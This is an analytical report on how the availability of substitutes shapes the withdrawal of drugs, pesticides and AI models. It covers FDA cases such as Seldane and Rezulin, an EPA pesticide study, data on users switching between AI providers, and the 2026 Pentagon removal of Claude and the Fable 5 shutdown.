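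Oxbryta was a daily pill for sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder in which misshapen red blood cells block the flow of blood and cause attacks of severe pain. It too had accelerated approval. Pfizer withdrew it worldwide in September 2024 after trials found more deaths and pain attacks among patients taking it than among those on placebo. The FDA (2024) said doctors could prescribe other approved medicines, but Pfizer's chief medical officer spoke of a disease with "limited treatment options", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Manufacturer withdraws treatment for sickle cell disease following concern over deaths*. WHYY's *Philadelphia health providers and patients seek a new treatment roadmap* reports that doctors in the city often prescribed Oxbryta alongside hydroxyurea, the usual first treatment, so the most obvious alternative for those patients was a drug they were already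 taking.

Makena and Oxbryta show that withdrawing a product can make sense even when it has no substitute. If using a product does more harm than going without it, users gain from losing it. Defenders of the claim can answer that it applies only to relied-on products, whose absence would hurt their users, and that neither drug was one. That is a fair answer for Makena, but it makes the claim harder to apply, because people often find out whether a product worked only when the dispute is nearly over. Women took Makena for 12 years in the belief that it helped. It was still uncertain whether Oxbryta helped when it was withdrawn. The FDA had not finished its own review, and SCDAA's *MARAC Statement* (2024), from an American sickle cell association, quotes Pfizer itself as writing that the excess of deaths and pain attacks needed "further assessment".

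### Whether regulators respond to the loss

The allergy drug Seldane offers something close to an experiment, because its substitutes changed while its known danger stayed much the same. When the FDA approved it in 1985, it was the first prescription antihistamine that did not make people drowsy. A few years later, researchers discovered that it could fatally disturb the heart's rhythm in people who had liver disease or took certain other drugs. Warnings reduced the dangerous combinations by almost 90 percent, but reports of fatal cases continued. Meadows (2002), writing in the FDA's own magazine, reports that the agency considered removing Seldane but decided against it because only one non-drowsy antihistamine would have been left.

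In July 1996 the FDA approved Allegra. Its active ingredient is the substance the body makes from Seldane, which provides nearly all of Seldane's benefit and does not disturb the heart. Less than six months later the agency proposed to withdraw Seldane. It wrote in the Federal Register (1997) that "because of the availability of" the new ingredient, the old one "is not shown to be safe". The legal basis for the withdrawal was therefore the arrival of a substitute rather than a new discovery about Seldane. Sales ended in February 1998.

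Hoechst Marion Roussel made both Seldane and Allegra, so it could move its customers to Allegra and had little reason to fight Seldane's withdrawal. Another firm was about to get approval for a cheap generic version of Seldane, and a withdrawal on safety grounds would keep the generic off the market too. According to The Pink Sheet's *HMR Seldane marketing future under discussion at FDA*, the approaching generic hastened the agency's review. These facts help explain why the withdrawal met little resistance, but not why the FDA had kept Seldane on sale before Allegra existed.

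The case of Rezulin, a diabetes drug, is similar but less clear. It went on sale in March 1997, and reports of liver damage began within months. In March 1999 an FDA expert panel concluded that its benefits still outweighed its risks. Stephen Clement, speaking for the American Diabetes Association, told the panel that Rezulin was the only drug that helped certain patients with severe insulin resistance, and that the FDA might need to reconsider once newer drugs arrived. Avandia went on sale that June and Actos in August. In March 2000 the FDA asked the maker to withdraw Rezulin, explaining that the two newer drugs "offer the same benefits as Rezulin without the same risk", according to *With demise of Rezulin, FDA suggests alternatives* (2000). By then the agency had received 88 reports of liver failure that it considered possibly or probably due to the drug, and 61 of those patients had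 died.

Even so, Avandia had been on sale for nine months before the FDA had Rezulin withdrawn. The agency needed time to see whether the new drugs were safer, and reports of liver failure kept coming, so the evidence of harm changed as well as the choice of substitutes. British regulators had withdrawn Rezulin over the same danger before either rival reached American pharmacies, while the FDA left it on sale. Elliott (2000) reports in *FDA Removes Rezulin From the U.S. Market* that several other European countries had also withdrawn it.

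People also disagreed about whether Rezulin's users ever lacked a substitute. The consumer group Public Citizen, which had called for the drug's withdrawal in 1998, argued that Rezulin's whole family of drugs worked less well than two older diabetes treatments, metformin and the sulfonylureas. If that was right, many patients could have switched from the beginning, and the FDA waited unnecessarily for a replacement of the same type.

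The agency removed other drugs faster because similar ones were on sale. *Drug Safety* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes a withdrawal as a judgment about risks and rewards "in the context of alternative treatments". It contrasts Rezulin with the antibiotic Raxar, which was withdrawn in 1999 after relatively few reports of harm because doctors had plenty of other antibiotics. Posicor, a heart drug that interacted dangerously with about 25 others, was on the market for less than a year. Meadows writes that the FDA saw no special benefit in it compared with other drugs in its class. Most of these explanations come from the agency, which has an interest in presenting a withdrawal as painless. Cases in which the agency treated similar dangers differently depending on the supply of alternatives would be more convincing.

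### Drugs from banned factories

The FDA has done something close to that with foreign factories. It can ban a factory from shipping drugs to the United States when inspectors find serious manufacturing faults. ProPublica, an American investigative news organization, reported in 2025 that since 2013 the agency had exempted at least 150 drugs or ingredients from such bans to avoid shortages. They came from more than 20 factories, nearly all in India. One was a Sun Pharma plant where inspectors had found what looked like metal shavings on equipment and water leaking near areas for sterile drugs. When the FDA banned the plant in late 2022, it exempted more than a dozen of its products. In 2023 it banned two factories owned by another company, Intas, and granted them more than 50 exemptions at the same time.

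The blocked and exempted drugs in each ban came from the same site with the same record of failed inspections, so general concern about the site can't explain why the FDA stopped some and admitted others. Contamination is more dangerous in an injection than in a pill, but the exempted drugs included injections. The FDA also removed a drug's exemption when it no longer feared a shortage. Intas told ProPublica that it never shipped some of its exempted drugs because the FDA had found other suppliers. Two and a half years after the ban on Sun's plant, five of its products were still exempt.

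Nobody outside the FDA can check that each exempted drug lacked another supplier. The agency told ProPublica that it kept no comprehensive list of exempted drugs, so the reporters reconstructed one from archived notices, which gave few reasons. It is also unclear how much the policy harmed patients, if at all. The FDA required the manufacturers to carry out extra quality checks but did not routinely test the drugs itself. ProPublica found more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three factories. The complaints cited about 70 hospitalizations and nine deaths, though the drugs may not have caused any of them.

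Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center for most of this period, called the exemptions "a practical approach" and said that without them the agency might have had to turn to an unknown manufacturer. Her critics answered that the agency had created the problem. It had approved more than 250 generic drugs from Sun since the late 2000s, while its inspectors kept finding faults in the company's factories. ProPublica reports that the FDA had declared the products of Sun's plant "adulterated", meaning made in a way that could have compromised their quality, as early as 2015, seven years before the ban. "They grew to be monsters and now we can't go back," said Peter Baker, a former inspector. If he is right, past leniency can cause a shortage of substitutes, which then becomes a reason for more leniency.

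### When the maker decides

Regulators rarely withdraw a product without the company's agreement. According to Meadows, by 2002 companies had agreed to every withdrawal the FDA asked for except that of the diabetes drug phenformin in the 1970s. A company may weigh its users' loss differently from a regulator, or barely consider it.

The FDA approved Lotronex (alosetron) in February 2000 for women with irritable bowel syndrome, which can be disabling. By November the agency had reports of 49 cases of intestinal damage from poor blood flow and 21 of severe constipation. *Alosetron tablets removed from market* (2001) reports that those 70 cases led to 34 hospital stays without surgery, 10 operations and 3 deaths. The FDA offered the maker, Glaxo Wellcome, a restricted program that would have kept the drug available to severely ill patients under close monitoring, but Glaxo chose to withdraw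 it completely. So many patients and doctors wrote to the agency that the FDA's Janet Woodcock answered them publicly. Her reply, *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* (2000), said that many users had taken the drug without serious harm and that the FDA remained ready to work on a plan for access.

Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, returned to the market in 2002 for a restricted group of patients. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) lists three other drugs that came back. One of them, tegaserod, treats the same condition and was off the market from 2007 to 2019.

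Tysabri, a drug for multiple sclerosis, was off the market for a shorter time. Its makers suspended sales in February 2005, about three months after its approval, because a few patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. In June 2006 the FDA allowed it back under a strict registration program, mainly for patients who had not responded to other treatments or could not tolerate them.

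The lack of good alternatives did not stop Glaxo or Tysabri's makers from taking their drugs off the market. It probably helped bring both drugs back, and it influenced who could get them. The FDA used the same approach with Propulsid, a heartburn drug linked to 80 deaths. Its maker announced in March 2000 that it would stop selling the drug but continued until July 14, to give patients and doctors time to choose another treatment. After that, severely ill patients who met certain medical criteria could still get it. In these cases, whether substitutes were available affected the terms of the withdrawal more clearly than the decision to withdraw.

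### Measuring the effect

Measuring how much substitutes matter requires comparing products that an authority withdrew with others it left on sale. Cropper and colleagues made this comparison for pesticides. The table gives their averages for the uses that the EPA banned and those it allowed, where a "use" is one pesticide on one crop.

| | 96 banned uses | 149 allowed uses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to growers in the first year | $2.9 million | $15.7 million |
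| Share for which the EPA expected a smaller harvest | 24% | 53% |
| Lifetime cancer risk to people applying the pesticide | 1.2 in 100 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| Share on which environmental groups commented | 73% | 33% |
| Share on which growers' organizations commented | 4% | 14% |

The figures for losses and cancer risk cover only the uses for which the EPA had estimates. Uses that growers could give up cheaply were more likely to be banned, but so were the most dangerous uses and those that environmental groups cared about. Cropper and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Each additional $1 million of expected loss lowered the chance of a ban by 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points. By that estimate, a use with the average loss of $9.1 million was about 6 to 10 points less likely to be banned than one with no loss.

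That effect is modest, but some crops had far more at stake. The EPA proposed three bans on alachlor and imposed none. When the agency knew that harvests would shrink but could not estimate the loss, this had about the same effect in the model as a loss of $33 million to $41 million. At the other extreme, the EPA banned the fungicide captan on 44 fruits and vegetables because growers would lose almost nothing, even though some of those uses carried a negligible risk of cancer.

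This is real evidence that substitutes influence decisions, but it has limits. The law required the EPA to weigh costs against risks, so the result may not apply to authorities with different instructions. The 245 decisions concerned only 19 chemicals, and 65 of the decisions were about captan alone, so they were hardly independent. Expected loss is also an imperfect measure of substitution, because it depends on the size of the crop. Cropper and colleagues point out that losing 0.1 percent of the revenue from corn costs far more in total than losing half the mango harvest, although the mango growers are much worse off.

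No study appears to have measured how alternatives affect the withdrawal of medicines, the source of most of the famous cases. Bindel and Seifert examined 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026 and concluded that the availability of alternatives helps determine which drugs go. Painkillers related to ibuprofen account for 13 of the removals and one family of antibiotics for 10, while cancer drugs are less prominent. They suggest that when many drugs treat the same condition, an uncommon danger is enough to make one of them replaceable. But companies have also sold many drugs in those two families, and more people have taken them, so more removals would be likely even if alternatives made no difference. Without a comparison group of similar drugs that stayed on sale, the count can't separate these explanations. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because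 of adverse drug reactions*, a worldwide review, also describes withdrawals without estimating what difference alternatives made.

### Rival explanations

Perhaps the severity and certainty of the harm matter more than substitutes do. The average cancer risk to people applying the pesticides was 80 times higher for the banned uses than for the allowed ones, and the EPA banned every use above certain levels of risk. Vioxx had many alternatives, but it was withdrawn only after a placebo-controlled trial had settled most of the doubt about its harm. Oxbryta and Makena were also withdrawn after trials.

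However, Raxar and captan were withdrawn on much weaker evidence of harm. This is how a regulator that weighs harm against loss should behave, requiring less proof when users can easily switch and more when they can't. Severity therefore doesn't rule out substitutes as an explanation, but it does contradict the idea that substitutes alone decide whether a product is withdrawn.

Liability can drive a product off the market even if it is not dangerous. In 1983 the maker of doxylamine, a popular drug for nausea in pregnancy, stopped selling it because of lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects. Later research disproved the link, and according to Bindel and Seifert the drug returned in 2013. Fear of lawsuits could also explain why Glaxo chose to withdraw Lotronex completely rather than restrict its sales, which would have brought in less money and still left the company exposed to claims.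 This is a guess, because the FDA's account of the talks does not give the company's reasons. The effect of liability is hard to separate from that of substitutes, because a company that kept selling a dangerous drug presumably has a weaker defense in court if patients could have used a safer one.

Lost revenue is less convincing as a general explanation, because companies have withdrawn best-selling drugs. Merck withdrew Vioxx at great cost to itself, and Rezulin had sales of $625 million in 1999, before its withdrawal. Some analysts had expected Oxbryta's sales to reach $750 million a year by the end of the decade, according to BioSpace's *Pfizer’s Oxbryta Withdrawal Leaves Sickle Cell Community Scrambling, Investors Reeling*. That was a small sum for Pfizer, which did not expect the loss to change its 2024 financial forecast.

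Revenue may explain delays better than substitutes do. The FDA first proposed to withdraw Makena in 2020 but took another two and a half years to make its final decision (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). Covis, which stood to lose a product, had requested a hearing and repeatedly tried to keep the drug on sale while it did more research, although the drug had no proven benefit for patients.

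Substitutes can affect a maker and its users in opposite ways. If a rival firm sells the substitute, users lose little from a withdrawal, but the maker may lose its customers for good. If the maker sells the substitute, as with Seldane and Allegra, both can accept the change easily. A company may also leave a market when its users have no good alternative. *“Market withdrawals” of medicines in Germany after AMNOG* describes drugs that makers took off the German market after a reform of drug pricing. More than 5,000 patients were taking one of them, an epilepsy drug that specialists valued for cases other drugs did not control. It had no newly discovered fault, so this was not a withdrawal in the sense used here, but the case shows that a maker with commercial reasons to leave may give little weight to whether its users have alternatives.

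Pressure from organized groups had a very large effect on the pesticide decisions. *An Analysis of EPA Pesticide Regulation*, published in Resources by three of the study's researchers, reports that comments from environmental groups raised the chance of a ban by 49 percentage points. Comments from growers' organizations lowered it by 27 points, and comments from academics, who mostly seem to have supported the growers or manufacturers, lowered it by 19. Each of these effects was larger than that of an average financial loss.

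The comparison partly understates the role of substitutes, because growers commented more often when they had more to lose, so some of their influence reflected a lack of substitutes. Environmental groups may have commented on the pesticides that the EPA already regarded as most suspect. Politics also mattered. Environmentalists widely saw Anne Burford, an EPA administrator, as unsympathetic, and their groups did not comment on any of the 75 decisions that the agency proposed under her. Growers made half of all their comments during her two years in office.

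Users of medicines have less chance to organize before a company acts. Lotronex patients wrote their letters after the drug was withdrawn. The Sickle Cell Society, a British charity, complained that Pfizer had given it no warning before withdrawing Oxbryta.

### Necessary, sufficient or contributing

A substitute is neither necessary nor sufficient for a product to be withdrawn. Makena and Oxbryta were withdrawn without one, though both may have done more harm than good. Lotronex is better evidence, because its maker withdrew it even though the FDA believed that it still helped some severely ill patients. Vioxx stayed on sale after its danger was known, even though its users had an alternative.

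Substitutes make a withdrawal more likely, other things being equal, as the pesticide study found. They can also tip a particular decision, as Allegra did for Seldane.

The earlier calculation of a withdrawal's harm shows when substitutes are likely to tip the decision. In that example, the substitute and the switch to it together did 3 units of harm to each user who changed over, and going without did 40 to each user who could not. If the product itself does less than 3 units of harm per user, withdrawing it does more harm than good even when everyone has a substitute. If it does more than 40, withdrawal is worthwhile even when nobody has one. Between those two values, the answer depends on the share of users who have a substitute.

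Seldane probably lay in that range, since it helped many people and seriously endangered a few. Makena and Oxbryta lay above it, because their users apparently lost little or nothing by going without. Vioxx is harder to place, because estimates of its danger rose between 2000 and 2004. The range is wide for products that people can't do without, such as ventilators, and narrow for merely convenient ones.

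Differences between countries are harder to fit into this scheme. Bindel and Seifert found that 25 of the drugs removed from the American market are still on sale in at least one European Union country, including 15 that the FDA itself withdrew. Some of those countries may lack a substitute that Americans have, but doctors and regulators in different countries also disagree about how much risk a given benefit justifies. A company deciding for itself whether to withdraw a product may consider its users' losses only as far as they affect its own.

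## How easily users can change to a rival AI model

Several companies sell AI models that answer questions, write text and produce software. The largest include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). If one of them had to suspend its models, most users could find a rival that does much the same work. It is less clear how quickly they could switch, or whether the rivals have enough computers to serve them all.

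### What replacing a model involves

A person who uses a chatbot can open another company's app, create an account and ask the same question within minutes. Moving saved conversations, files and ways of working takes longer. Nordqvist (2026) considers this effort alongside the subscription price in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. Someone who asks only occasional questions has almost nothing to move.

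A company has more to do, because its software sends requests to the model. If it buys through an aggregator, a marketplace that offers many makers' models through a single connection, it may be able to redirect those requests by changing one setting. The leading aggregator, OpenRouter, also lets developers name a fallback model, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Without an aggregator, engineers have to adapt the software to the rival's format.

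Even the same model can behave differently when another company runs it. Makers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone with enough computers can host it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts of the same model differed in speed, in the length of text they accepted and in how they reported errors. Software that expects a particular error code may break when it receives an empty message instead.

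The company must also rewrite its prompts, the instructions it gives the model, because models respond differently to the same wording. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a report for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quotes an executive whose company had tuned all its prompts for OpenAI's models. The prompts ran to many pages, and changing models could take "a lot of engineering time".

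That executive was describing agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in many steps and uses tools such as a database or a search engine. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a small difference in one answer can spoil all the later steps. In October 2026 the average agent conversation on OpenRouter had 112 turns, compared with 6 for human users, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). This kind of use is the hardest to move to another model, and it has also grown fastest. Agents' share of the text that the platform processed rose from 19 percent in December 2025 to 79 percent in November 2026.

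Before relying on the new model, a careful company tests it on cases with known answers. The company may also need a contract, a security review and new training for staff.

| Step | Simple or well-prepared use | Complex use |
|---|---|---|
| Get access to a rival model | Minutes | Weeks, if it needs a new contract |
| Redirect requests | Minutes | Days |
| Rewrite prompts | Hours | Weeks |
| Retest outputs | Hours | Weeks or months |
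| Reconnect tools and data | Little or nothing to do | Days or weeks |
| Obtain security, legal and management approval | None for a private user | Months |

These times are rough estimates because no published study appears to have timed the steps. A company can do some steps at the same time, and in an emergency its managers might approve a rival in days. They could also skip much of the testing, but then they would be switching from a model with a known fault to one that nobody has checked for faults in that job.

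### What paying consumers do

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of consumers, examines American credit and debit card transactions from January 2021 to April 2026, covering 174 million consumers. The main analysis uses only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, so that the records are more likely to come from the person's main card, which leaves 82 million people. In April 2026, 2.9 percent of consumers paid for at least one of the four big services. 2.4 percent paid OpenAI and 0.5 percent paid Anthropic.

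Kitson (2026) reports in *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* that 77 percent of OpenAI's new paying customers were still subscribers after one month, 55 percent after six months and about 45 percent after a year. Anthropic had kept around 30 percent after a year, and Google a little over 20 percent.

Low retention shows that people leave readily, but not that they go to a rival. A former subscriber may have moved to the free version of the same chatbot, started using an employer's account or given up on chatbots, and card records would look the same in each case. Similarly, the study estimates that a 10 percent price increase would lose a service 46 percent of its paying customers, but some of them would presumably keep using it without paying.

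When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of people paying only its rival who start paying the releasing company the next month rises by around 25 percent. This is presumably a relative increase, so if 1 percent normally did so in a month, 1.25 percent would after a release. Egan and colleagues also built a statistical model of demand and found that people differ much more in how much they want AI at all than in which company they prefer. They conclude that consumers increasingly see the services as close substitutes.

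App-store data suggest less direct switching. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a paper summarized by the University of Maryland's Smith School, covers seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth across all the assistants, with little evidence that users left one app for another. Both findings could be right, because a person can keep several free apps but may want to pay for only one.

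Few people already pay for a backup model. In a panel of American email receipts, YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* counts 43,296 people who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. About 6 percent of them (2,439) also paid for Claude. Of those who did not, 80.4 percent still paid for ChatGPT six months later. That is far above the 55 percent in the card data, partly because Egan and colleagues followed new customers, while YipitData included all existing subscribers, some of whom had paid for years. YipitData may also have missed some cancellations. Still, longstanding subscribers probably leave less often, and they are likely to have the most saved work to move.

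### What companies do

Surveys suggest that most companies could easily switch to a rival model. After the US government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, Cripps, in *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot*, cited a16z research showing that 81 percent of enterprises ran three or more families of AI models, "up from 13% last year". An increase that large would mean that many companies had acquired alternatives within about a year.

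The original paper, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), gives the earlier figure as 68 percent. Cripps seems to have mistaken the rise of 13 percentage points for the starting level. The 81 percent also includes companies that were only testing some of the models. A contractor for a16z, which invests in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at very large companies and did not choose them at random.

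Other surveys support this. Most of the 323 business leaders in a May 2025 survey described by Harvard D3 reported using several models. Datadog, which sells tools for monitoring AI models, reports in *State of AI Engineering* that around 70 percent of software teams run three or more.

Demirer and colleagues obtained records of companies' metered use of models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The share of companies using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025, but at most of those companies, a single model accounted for over 90 percent of use. The researchers interpret this as experimentation rather than reliance on several models. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a company using two models there would often have lost both if OpenAI had suspended its service. However,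 Azure's records would not show whether a company bought Claude from another cloud service.

In a16z's 2025 survey, companies bought from several makers mainly because different models were good at different jobs, such as writing or programming, so one model may not be able to take over another's work. A company that uses Claude for code and ChatGPT for customer service already has a contract with a rival if either fails, which saves weeks, but it still has to rewrite and retest its prompts.

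*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used OpenRouter data to study three model releases in early 2025. The new models gained users quickly, then leveled off within weeks. Some mainly attracted new demand, while others took demand from existing models. In a follow-up paper, Fradkin and Demirer found that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one as customers adopted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, while use of rival models from OpenAI and Google barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, seems to have added new use without displacing much use of other models.

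These comparisons cover about 20 days on either side of a release, on the assumption that nothing else important happened at the same time. If they are right, the closest substitute for a Claude model was another Claude model. That helps users when a company suspends one model but keeps its other models running, provided those models do not have the same fault. It is weak evidence of how well users would manage if they had to leave the company.

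Some companies stay with an old model even when a better one is available. Li and colleagues studied requests to open-weight models through AI Ping, a Chinese service, in the last three months of 2025. Companies were still using Qwen2.5-72B after its maker had released newer versions, and DeepSeek's newer models had not fully replaced V3 and R1. Li and colleagues suggest, as a plausible explanation, that companies keep a version because it has passed their own tests, their prompts are tuned to it and its costs are under control. They warn that their data do not follow individual customers over time, so they cannot show that switching costs kept anyone from moving.

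Price differences between hosts also suggest that users are slow to switch. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when several hosts offered the same open-weight model on OpenRouter, a 10 percent higher price went with only about 11 percent less use. One might expect a much larger drop for a nearly identical product, but the estimate reflects reactions to day-to-day price changes, and OpenRouter's automatic routing made some of the choices.

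OpenRouter measures use in tokens, short pieces of text that are often parts of words. Open-weight models handled 31 percent of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78 percent in the week of November 23, 2026. Use of closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still grew roughly fifteenfold, from about 3.7 trillion tokens a week to 55 trillion, as the weekly total rose from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion. Closed models also still received nearly three-quarters of all spending. Most of the change in shares came from new work, much of it by agents. Users could choose a model for that work without having to rewrite old prompts.

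### When everyone has to switch at once

Like customers who leave over a small price rise, people who switch AI models voluntarily are the ones who find it easiest. They can also choose a quiet week and run both models side by side until the new one works. If the old model is suspended, users can't compare its answers with the new one's. However, voluntary switching could understate coverage in one respect, because some companies would manage well enough with a rival model but have no pressing reason to move.

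Rivals may also lack the capacity to serve everyone who needs to switch. Suppose the suspended company serves 30 units of demand and its rivals together serve 70, using 85 percent of their computing capacity. The rivals' total capacity is 70 ÷ 0.85, or about 82 units, which leaves about 12 spare. They could take only about 41 percent of the displaced demand, even if every user could switch that day.

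| Share of rivals' capacity already in use | Rivals' total capacity | Spare capacity | Displaced demand they can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 30 | 100% |
| 85% | 82.4 | 12.4 | 41% |
| 95% | 73.7 | 3.7 | 12% |

The size of the suspended company matters as much as how busy its rivals are. If it carried 10 units and its rivals carried 90 while running at the same 85 percent of capacity, they would have almost 16 units spare and could take all its users. In the original example, rivals that expanded by 5 percent a month would need about four months to absorb all the displaced demand, assuming total demand did not grow. Users could shorten the wait by postponing less urgent work or using smaller models, which need less computing. Unless the rivals rationed access, their existing customers would also get slower answers and failed requests.

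AI companies rarely publish how much of their computing capacity is idle, so the evidence for 2026 is indirect. OpenRouter processed 182 trillion tokens in the week of November 9 and 250 trillion two weeks later, a 37 percent increase, and the number of companies hosting models on the platform grew from 78 to 131 over the year. Hosts of open-weight models can evidently take on much extra work at short notice. However, agents reread the same text many times, and hosts can store that text and process it with less computing, so a 37 percent rise in tokens may require a much smaller rise in computing.

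OpenRouter's growth is also weak evidence about spare capacity at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose customers would look for another model of similar quality. Demirer and colleagues found signs of limited capacity even among hosts of open-weight models in 2025, when heavier use seemed to go with slower output.

### Users attached to one model

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model, from the app. OpenAI was updating a product rather than withdrawing a dangerous one, but the case is a useful test of how easily users switch because the replacement met almost every condition. GPT-5 was in the same app, cost nothing extra and did better on most standard benchmarks, and OpenAI had enough computers to offer it to everyone.

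Many users protested anyway. They missed GPT-4o's warmer, more talkative manner, and some described it as a friend or said they relied on it for emotional support. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and the company did so within days.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the demand because free users could no longer choose GPT-4o. Since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, 0.1 percent could still mean several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. In the six months after the first removal, most users had grown used to the newer models, and OpenAI had adjusted those models' personality in response to the complaints.

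A test of how well a model solves problems would not have identified the people who valued GPT-4o as a companion. Cripps makes a related argument that, for marketing agencies, creative work is harder to move to another model than research or data analysis because each model writes with its own rhythm. An agency can adjust its prompts until a new model sounds close enough, but GPT-4o's companion users may not accept any imitation.

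### Companies cut off by their supplier

Programming tools such as Windsurf and Cursor give software developers access to models from several makers. Each has had a supplier cut it off for commercial reasons. These cases show how a company copes when it loses a model that its rivals can still use.

In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than five days' notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. The same models were available through other companies' cloud services, so Windsurf needed no new prompts or tests, but at first it could not get enough capacity from them. It restricted access to Claude, offered Google's Gemini at a discount and told customers they could connect their own Anthropic accounts. Anthropic restored direct access in July, after another company, Cognition, had bought Windsurf.

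Cursor had more time. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, bought Cursor in August 2026 for about $60 billion, and on August 28 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company did not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of use. OpenAI proposed to end access on November 12, the longest notice the contract provided for, but refused to supply any new models in the meantime.

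Cursor also depended much less on the supplier it was losing. Hart (2026) reports in *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12* that co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI accounted for 5 percent of Cursor's AI traffic. Truell had an interest in making the loss look small, and some developers may have used only OpenAI's models, but they could switch to another model within Cursor. Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July. Anthropic said it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor*, and Truell said that talks with OpenAI were under way.

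The law gave Cursor little help. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, points out that Europe's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off. Cursor's notice period came from its contract, but a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault might have to end supply at once.

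A safety suspension would also be harder to absorb because it would affect every customer on the same day. Anthropic could offer Cursor more computing power in 2026 partly because OpenAI's other customers were not asking for it too.

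## Two AI withdrawals of 2026: Claude at the Pentagon and Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, everyone who used Claude Fable 5 lost access when Anthropic switched it off to comply with a government order. Anthropic had released the model only three days earlier. In March, the US Department of Defense had begun removing all of Anthropic's models from its systems under an order that allowed six months for the change. Both cases involved the same company's models and orders from the same administration, so neither factor can explain why one withdrawal took a day and the other more than half a year.

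### How the Pentagon came to ban Claude

Anthropic announced a $200 million defense contract in July 2025. Its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons act without human control. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, and on February 26 the company refused. These details come from a federal appeals court's opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

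The Pentagon acted before it had a replacement for Claude, although officials had considered the need for one. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted a senior official in mid-February as saying that the department might end the partnership, but that there would have to be "an orderly replacement".

On February 27, about an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump announced that federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology. After the deadline passed, Hegseth said he was labeling the company a supply-chain risk, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

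News reports give different dates for the designation because it took several steps:

- February 27: Hegseth announced it on social media.
- March 3: He made the formal determination.
- March 4: Anthropic received the notice by email.
- March 5: News organizations reported that the department had formally notified the company.
- March 6: The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most.

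The 180 days ran out on September 2.

The department's reasons included a fear of losing Claude without warning. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote a memorandum that cited Anthropic's refusal of the new terms and its ability to change the model's behavior. He also described an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a secret operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no "kill switch". Part of the case for withdrawing Claude was therefore that the military relied on it and had no replacement if Anthropic ended access.

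### Why rival models could not step in at once

Anyone could buy ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok in March 2026, but a model must pass strict security reviews before it can run on the military's classified networks. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to pass them, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Until shortly before the ban, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run there. On the day of the order, substitutes could therefore cover almost none of the classified work, even though rival models were probably capable of much of it.

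Contractors expected the reviews to be slow. One told Air Force Times that recertifying systems built on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, put the time at 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. He was describing the usual process, which the Pentagon could presumably speed up for work it considered urgent.

Replacing Claude would require work beyond the reviews. Maven, a platform made by the software company Palantir, supplies the military with intelligence analysis and helps it choose targets. It used prompts and automated workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the software. Staff elsewhere in the department expected to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

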